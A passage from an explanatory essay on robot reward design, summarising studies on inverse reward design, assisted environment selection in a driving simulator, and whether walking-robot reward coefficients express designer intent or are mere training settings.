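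In further grid experiments, the method's advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five on every map, the designer has to balance everything at once anyway, and the two methods did about equally well. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

For each map in these experiments, Ratner and colleagues also estimated how many different rewards lead to the desired path. When many did, participants needed less time, but the resulting rewards had higher regret in new environments. If almost any coefficients work, tuning is easy and the result reveals little about what the designer wants. A walking reward that was hard to tune may therefore be better evidence of intent than one that worked immediately.

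The desired path was on the screen in these experiments, so nobody had to decide what good behaviour was. But an engineer might want slightly different things on stairs and on flat ground, or make a mistake on one of them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that when two rewards conflict because at least one is wrong, multiplying their probabilities can make every candidate look very unlikely. They propose keeping a wider range of candidates in that case, but tested this only on a toy problem.

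### Proposing environments that expose faults

Ratner and colleagues chose the environments in advance, whereas *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has a program choose them. After each of the designer's revisions, the program estimates which true rewards are still plausible. It then looks for the environment where the next revision would rule out the most of these rewards, and shows the designer how the robot would behave there.

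He and Dragan tested this in a simplified driving simulator, where a car has to merge into the left lane of a road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward has six terms, including speed, control effort and distance from other cars. The program chose each new scene from 64 random candidates, which took about four minutes. They compared this method with picking scenes at random and with picking the most crowded ones.

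With simulated designers, the program's choices led to better rewards than either alternative. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, such as an almost empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash. Crowded scenes were less useful, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with the problems they caused.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds with each method. The experts' preferences were unknown, so He and Dragan judged the results by seven criteria outside the reward, such as speeding, collisions and leaving the road. The rewards that experts revised on the program's scenes led to the fewest violations on average.

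An engineer tuning a walking robot could use the same idea to decide which slope, push or command to watch next. The obstacle is computing time. He and Dragan could plan about 158 trajectories a second, and each proposal required solving every candidate scene under 500 possible rewards. With a walking policy, each of those rewards would need its own training run. They describe efficiently combining the method with reinforcement learning as an open problem.

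None of these experiments used a physical robot, and hardware tests of related methods seem to be rare. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chooses environments in which an expert's demonstrations reveal the most about the reward, but its tests are in mazes and simulated control tasks. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023) learns from expert driving which ground a vehicle should avoid and how uncertain that judgement is. According to the paper, researchers seldom evaluate such learned costs by using them to steer a real vehicle. It is unknown whether inverse reward design would recover anything useful from a hand-tuned walking reward.

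### Reward as a training instrument

All these methods assume that the designer meant the reward to express what they wanted. Many engineers would disagree and say they chose it to get a robot to walk. On this view, a reward is a training tool, like the learning rate, and it is a mistake to ask what its coefficients mean. Singh and colleagues' distinction between reward and fitness supports this view. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* illustrates the distinction with a grasping reward that has terms for moving the gripper close to the object, touching it and lifting it. The designer judges the reward by how reliably the trained robot picks things up, and may not care about the gripper's distance from the object at all.

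The way walking robots work also favours this view. The robot in the mud example plans with its reward, so a wrong coefficient can send it into mud the first time it encounters any. A walking policy, by contrast, uses its reward only during training. If it fails on mud, the cause is what it learned, and changing a coefficient has no effect until someone retrains it.

Knox and colleagues accept part of the argument. They object to tuning a reward that defines the task, because the problem shouldn't change to suit a particular learner. But they consider trial and error appropriate for shaping terms, which are part of the solution, and for cases where watching the robot has changed the designer's understanding of the task. Most walking rewards, however, don't separate task-defining terms from shaping terms.

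The view that the coefficients are only training settings becomes hard to defend when someone reuses the reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain that if a robot stays in the environment where its designer tuned the reward, two rewards that lead to the same behaviour are equally good. In a new environment they can lead to different behaviour, and then it matters which is closer to what the designer wants. Engineers often copy reward tables to new robots and terrains. An engineer who treated the coefficients as training settings has no reason to expect them to rank behaviours sensibly in the new setting.

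If the reward doesn't express the engineer's intent, the usual alternatives are tests on the finished policy and limits in physical units. Both are easier to interpret than a coefficient, since "no foot slips faster than 0.1 m/s" means the same on any robot. He and Dragan describe seven criteria that serve as tests of this kind, but give two reasons not to rely on them alone. First, breaking a rule is sometimes right, as when a car brakes uncomfortably hard because of an accident ahead. Second, the rules cover only some bad behaviour. In several of the scenes that the experts rated worst, the car broke none of the seven rules, and in some of these it narrowly missed another car.

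A single measure of success is weaker still. Lee and colleagues observe that robots trained with rewards selected by success rate often reach the goal without following the instructions. The test itself can also be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that some task descriptions were inaccurate and that the camera angle hid the outcome in some video clips. A vision-language model had scored those clips anyway, and the researchers discovered the problem only when they watched them.

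Limits also leave some trade-offs undecided. In the nine-run log, the gaits with slip coefficients of 1,000 and 10,000 would both pass a slip limit of 0.1 m/s. The engineer preferred the first because it was faster, and a slip limit can't represent that preference. The engineer would have to add a speed test or decide how much speed a further reduction in slip is worth.
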